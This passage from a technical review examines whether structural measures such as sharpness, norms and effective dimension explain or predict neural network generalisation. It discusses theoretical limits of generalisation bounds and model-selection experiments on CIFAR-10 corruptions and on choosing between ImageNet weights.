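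As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model for stronger coupling. *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance* (2026) comes closest. It adds a correction to the matrices of a Transformer's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and this reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of each layer's Jacobian. Performance improved on image and language tasks, but a lower ratio makes a network easier to train, which could explain the gain. The method also changes each layer's Jacobian without aligning it with those of other layers, so it does not test the coupling hypothesis.

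### Can theorems fill the gap?

A proven bound could help establish a causal link, as Jiang and colleagues note, but almost all existing bounds are too loose to do so. A valid bound can also contain a quantity that has no effect on the error, as the bound for the support vector machine does.

Some bounds also move in the wrong direction. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST, one image per step, until 99% of the training images had an output margin of at least 10. With m training images,

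test error ∝ m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68

Using ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds rose because the distance from initialisation grew roughly as m^0.4 and the product of spectral norms roughly as m, where m is the number of training examples. This growth outweighed the division by √m in the bounds. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

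Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. It guarantees that training error and true risk are close simultaneously for every function in some set. They construct examples, including a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, in which gradient descent finds functions with a true risk of at most ε. Even if the set contains only such functions, the best possible two-sided guarantee of this kind allows a gap of at least 1 − ε. The learned boundary is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training examples. These hardly affect new data, but one can construct an unlucky dataset that falls almost entirely on them, and a uniform guarantee has to cover that dataset too. The proof applies to their examples, and they say it doesn't rule out that uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation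 such as weight decay.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, ask whether someone could find a better measure C for which

true risk < training error + C(trained function, training data)

is always nearly exact. They call such a bound uniformly tight if the two sides are close for every learning algorithm and every source of data. They prove that none exists in the overparameterised setting, where the training data leave too many possible answers open.

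Their quantitative version covers classification error when some function in the class labels the data perfectly. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With at most d/2 training examples, any estimate of the true risk that uses only the trained function and the training data is off by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

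An example with 100 equally likely inputs, 50 of them used for training, shows where the 1/8 comes from. Nothing is known about how the labels relate to the inputs. An arbitrary algorithm that fits the training data will get about half of the 50 unseen inputs wrong, so its true risk is about 25%. Another algorithm may happen to output the correct function, which has a risk of zero. In both cases the estimator is given a function that fits all 50 training examples, and nothing in that information distinguishes the two cases. The best compromise is an estimate of 12.5%, which is off by 1/8 in either case. Formally, any estimator fails at least half the time either on the algorithms that output the correct function or on about half of all combinations of fitting algorithm and labelling.

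Knowing the algorithm helps only partly, because a second theorem shows that if an algorithm learns some sufficiently rich set of problems well, no estimator can be accurate for it on all problems. For one family of algorithms that learn linear rules in modular arithmetic with 11 possible answers, every estimator is off by at least 0.45 in more than 40% of cases.

These results average over labellings that are mostly random, whereas the labels of photographs follow patterns. They don't show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset, and they don't rule out tight bounds that assume something about the data or the training method. Gastpar and colleagues believe that the bounds based on spectral norms, path norms and sharpness fall under their first theorem, but they acknowledge that others may disagree, or may not regard uniform tightness as important. The theorems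 also concern the numerical value of the risk, and a measure could rank ordinary image classifiers correctly without providing a tight bound for any of them. The proofs therefore don't contradict the correlations in the large comparisons, but they do mean that a theorem can explain such a correlation only if it states which data and training methods it relies on.

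## Are these measures useful for choosing between trained models?

A structural measure could help someone choose between trained models even if it has no causal effect on generalisation, because the choice requires a good ranking but not an explanation for it. But the measure would have to improve on testing each model on held-out data, which takes little compute.

That alternative is hard to beat. In the CIFAR-10 grid of Jiang and colleagues, the best measure ranked similar networks about as well as an estimate of each generalisation gap with a typical error of two points. For a network that misclassifies 10% of new images, a test on n labelled images has a standard error of

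√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

which is two points when n is 225. For a network that misclassifies 20%, it takes 400 images. So a few hundred labelled images would have been about as useful as the best of more than 40 measures for comparing similar networks, and more useful for comparing very different ones.

However, held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data, and people may use the model on different data. Structural measures are more likely to add information in that case. Two studies from 2026 tested this, one with degraded images and one with new classes of object.

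### Degraded images

Nakai and colleagues trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10: a three-layer network, a ResNet and Network-in-Network. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and kept 20% of the training images for validation. They then tested the networks on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C and the short sequences of gradually perturbed images in CIFAR-10-P. The target was training accuracy minus accuracy on these altered images.

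A candidate set consists of runs with the same architecture, from the same hyperparameter sweep, tested on the same kind of altered images. The team chose one run from each set by a fixed rule, such as "lowest sharpness", without using the altered images. They scored the choice by its normalised regret:

normalised regret = (gap of chosen run − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

Suppose five runs have gaps of 20, 22, 25, 28 and 30 points, and the rule selects the run with the 22-point gap. The regret is 2 points out of a possible 10, or 0.2. The best choice scores 0, the worst scores 1, and random choice would average 0.5 in this set.

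These are the averages over 26 candidate sets:

| Rule | Normalised regret | 95% interval | Chosen run in best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest magnitude-aware sharpness relative to initialisation | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 | 58% |
| Lowest input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 | 65% |
| Highest validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 | 58% |
| Lowest training loss after training | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 | 50% |
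| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 | 20% |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 | 23% |

The sharpness measure in the first row differs from the one in the 2019 comparison. Nakai and colleagues add random noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of the weights in each layer, and record the largest rise in loss over several attempts. They multiply this by the distance that the weights w have moved from their starting values w₀:

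measure = largest rise in loss × ‖w − w₀‖ / √(number of weights)

The rise in loss must provide the useful information, because distance from initialisation alone had a regret of 0.753, the worst of all 40 measures.

Both leading measures clearly beat random choice, but their advantage over validation accuracy is small and uncertain. If the gaps in a set ranged over ten points, the model chosen by sharpness would have a gap 1.3 points larger than the smallest in the set, on average, compared with 1.8 points for the model chosen by validation accuracy. The intervals around these averages overlap widely. They are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 26 sets were independent, when the sets come from only 13 groups of runs, each counted once for corrupted images and once for perturbed images.

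The two measures also lead a list of 40 that the team ranked after seeing the results, so luck may have contributed to their scores. Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem. For each of ten candidate sets, the team picked the measure that had done best on the other nine with one kind of altered image, perturbed or corrupted, and then applied it to the remaining set with the other kind. The regret was 0.196 on perturbed images and 0.274 on corrupted ones, compared with 0.197 and 0.247 for choosing the model with the lowest training loss. A measure chosen beforehand therefore had no advantage over training loss, which every training run already provides.

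How much the new images differ from the old ones may also matter. At the mildest of five levels of corruption, validation accuracy and the input-gradient norm had almost the same regret, 0.129 and 0.131. At the most severe level, the figures were 0.365 and 0.116. This is consistent with accuracy on clean images becoming less informative as corruption increases. But there were only four or five candidate sets at each of these levels, and at the second mildest level validation accuracy had much lower regret than the input-gradient norm (0.171 compared with 0.319).

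### The filter and the small-gap problem

The main results include only runs with a training loss of 0.01 or less, which removed about a quarter of the 12,975 runs. Nakai and colleagues did not fix this threshold in advance. Without it, there are 28 candidate sets, and the difference between sharpness and validation accuracy becomes much larger:

| Rule | Regret with filter | Regret without filter |
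|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness relative to initialisation | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Path norm (22 sets) | 0.435 | 0.153 |

The apparently stronger evidence for sharpness here is misleading because regret is measured on the generalisation gap. A poorly trained network can have a small gap because it does badly on both training and test images, and a rule that selects it then gets a low regret.

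Poorly trained networks have often moved less from their starting weights, which lowers the sharpness measure in the table. They may also have smaller path norms. Part of the improvement without the filter could therefore come from selecting networks that learned too little.

The filter largely prevents this. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so a network with an average loss of 0.01 can misclassify at most about 1.4% of its training images. Its gap is therefore within 1.4 points of its error rate on the altered images. This makes the filtered results more relevant to someone who wants an accurate model, even though the threshold was chosen late. Nakai and colleagues claim only to have tested the selection of runs with small gaps.

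### Tuning the learning rate

An average over whole candidate sets can also hide failures in the comparisons people make most often. For Network-in-Network on corrupted images, Nakai and colleagues calculated sign-errors, the share of pairs of models that a measure ranks in the wrong order. When only the learning rate changed, many measures did no better than chance, and some did worse. The measures were more reliable when only the weight decay changed.

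Results were mixed for the three-layer network, where the target was the drop in accuracy from clean to altered images. Across learning rates, plain sharpness scored 0.46 for perturbed images but only 0.13 for corrupted ones. The low score for corrupted images is a serious weakness in a tool for choosing between runs, since the learning rate is usually among the first settings people tune.

### New classes of object

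A harder test is whether a network's internal signals are useful for classes it has never seen. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and then trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each network's last internal layer to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes. They tried to predict the probe's accuracy using only CIFAR-10 images.

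Their measures describe the cloud of points that each class forms in the last internal layer. Suppose someone projects P such clouds onto a few randomly chosen directions. With enough directions, a linear classifier can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions for which this works at least half the time, and it equals

critical dimension = P × D / [ U × (1 + 1/R²) ]

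The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud extends, based mainly on the points that matter for separating the classes. The effective radius R is the size of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. The effective utility U lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses the clouds without making them easier to separate. For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and U = 0.9, the critical dimension is about 11, and halving D would halve it.

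A low effective dimension thus makes the *original* classes easier to separate. For new classes, Chou and colleagues found the opposite. On their conference poster, Chou and colleagues report these correlations with probe accuracy on CIFAR-100, among networks with the same architecture and optimiser (SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam):

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, SGD | Effective dimension, SGD | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, AdamW | Effective dimension, AdamW |
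|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG19 | −0.96 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Effective dimension had a clearly positive correlation in all ten groups. The correlation for test accuracy was much less consistent. Among the VGG19 and MobileNet networks trained with SGD, those with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 did much worse on the new classes.

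Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with a low effective dimension have specialised too much. A network can discard nearly everything that distinguishes one cat from another and still tell cats from aeroplanes, but a later task may need those details.

Within each group, the networks differed only in learning rate, weight decay and random seed, so learning rate or weight decay could produce the correlation. This is less of a problem for prediction, especially when the user does not know how a model was trained. But it means the measure may fail on models trained with other methods.

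The result is also specific to new classes. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although it did not always work. This agrees fairly well with the small difference Nakai and colleagues found between validation accuracy and the best structural measures.

### Old weights or new weights?

Chou and colleagues then tested whether these measures could guide a choice that practitioners face. The PyTorch library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures, and the second set has the higher ImageNet accuracy. The team measured effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images for both sets of weights in 20 architectures. When both measures were clearly higher for one set, they predicted that this set would do better on new tasks. They tested the predictions with linear probes on nine datasets, including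 images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

They report that 73.02% of the predictions were correct, compared with 37.22% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. The two figures cover different comparisons. The first corresponds to 92 correct predictions out of 126, for the 14 architectures in their results table, and the second to 67 out of 180, for all 20. Counting from the table gives a fairer comparison on the same 126 cases:

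| Rule | Correct choices out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always the newer weights) | 40 |
| Always the older weights | 85 |
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 |

The measures selected the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, which accounts for most of their success. They beat the rule "always take the older weights" only because of Wide ResNet-50, where they correctly selected the newer weights on eight of nine datasets. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to a single family, RegNet. So there is little evidence that the measures can distinguish good weights from bad ones, beyond detecting the newer training method.

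The differences can be large enough to matter, though. One RegNet's newer weights raised its ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered its probe accuracy on aircraft from 42.8% to 25.9%. Its effective dimension also fell, from 11.1 to 8.6. Someone choosing between the two sets of weights by ImageNet accuracy alone would have picked the worse one for the aircraft task.

Several simpler measures did about as well. Across all the measures and pairs that Chou and colleagues tried, the share of correct predictions ranged from 62% to 76%. The advantage of better starting weights also faded when the team retrained all the weights on the new task instead of only a linear classifier. Both versions then reached similar accuracy, although networks starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

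Choosing between different architectures is a separate problem. In *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2025) tested pretrained CLIP and EfficientNet models with linear probes, adding noise to the images and including unseen classes. They found that most existing theoretical estimates of generalisation did not correlate with the results.

### When is a measure worth computing?

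The case for using a structural measure is strongest when someone has to judge a model without labelled data. The Jacobian norm needs only unlabelled images, and weight spectra need no data. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) relates the performance of 52 pretrained ImageNet models to a version of effective dimension that needs no labels. But the two leading measures in the study by Nakai and colleagues are calculated from the loss, so they need labelled images.

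Unlabelled data also allows more direct methods, such as ATC, which estimates accuracy from a model's predictions on unlabelled examples of the new kind. Nakai and colleagues did not compare their measures with ATC, so their results don't show whether a structural measure would do better.

A second case arises when a developer expects the data to change but does not yet know what the new data will look like. For example, effective dimension might help in choosing a general-purpose image model for later tasks. Once the task is known and some labelled examples are available, the developer can compare the candidates directly by training a linear probe on each. Language models can also be tested directly. Aubry and colleagues measured coupling on benchmark questions, but anyone who has the questions and their answers can score the model on them.

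A third possible use is monitoring a training run. In the modular-arithmetic experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues, sensitivity was already falling while the training loss was still flat. But many measures rise or fall throughout training whether or not the network is improving, and there is no general threshold for stopping. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise poorly. A falling dimension can therefore mean that the network is learning useful features or, later on, that it is becoming too specialised. Validation accuracy is easier to interpret and takes only one pass through the validation images, whereas the sharpness measure above takes a pass for every sample of noise.

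Anyone who uses a structural measure should report how well validation accuracy and trivial rules, such as "lowest training loss" or "older weights", would have done on the same models. Showing what the measure adds to them would be even more useful. Nakai and colleagues did this for calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Choosing the run with the lowest calibration error on training images gave a regret of 0.206. Removing the part that training loss and accuracy could predict raised the regret to 0.307, eliminating more than half of the advantage over random choice. Without the filter on training loss, however, the adjusted version did better than the original. They did not test whether sharpness or the input-gradient norm improves a choice based on validation accuracy, which practitioners would most want to know.

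A report should also give the exact formula, the direction of the prediction and any filter, and state which of these the researchers fixed before seeing the results. Separate results for each hyperparameter would reveal failures like those that occur when the learning rate varies. The report should give the chosen model's accuracy as well as its generalisation gap.
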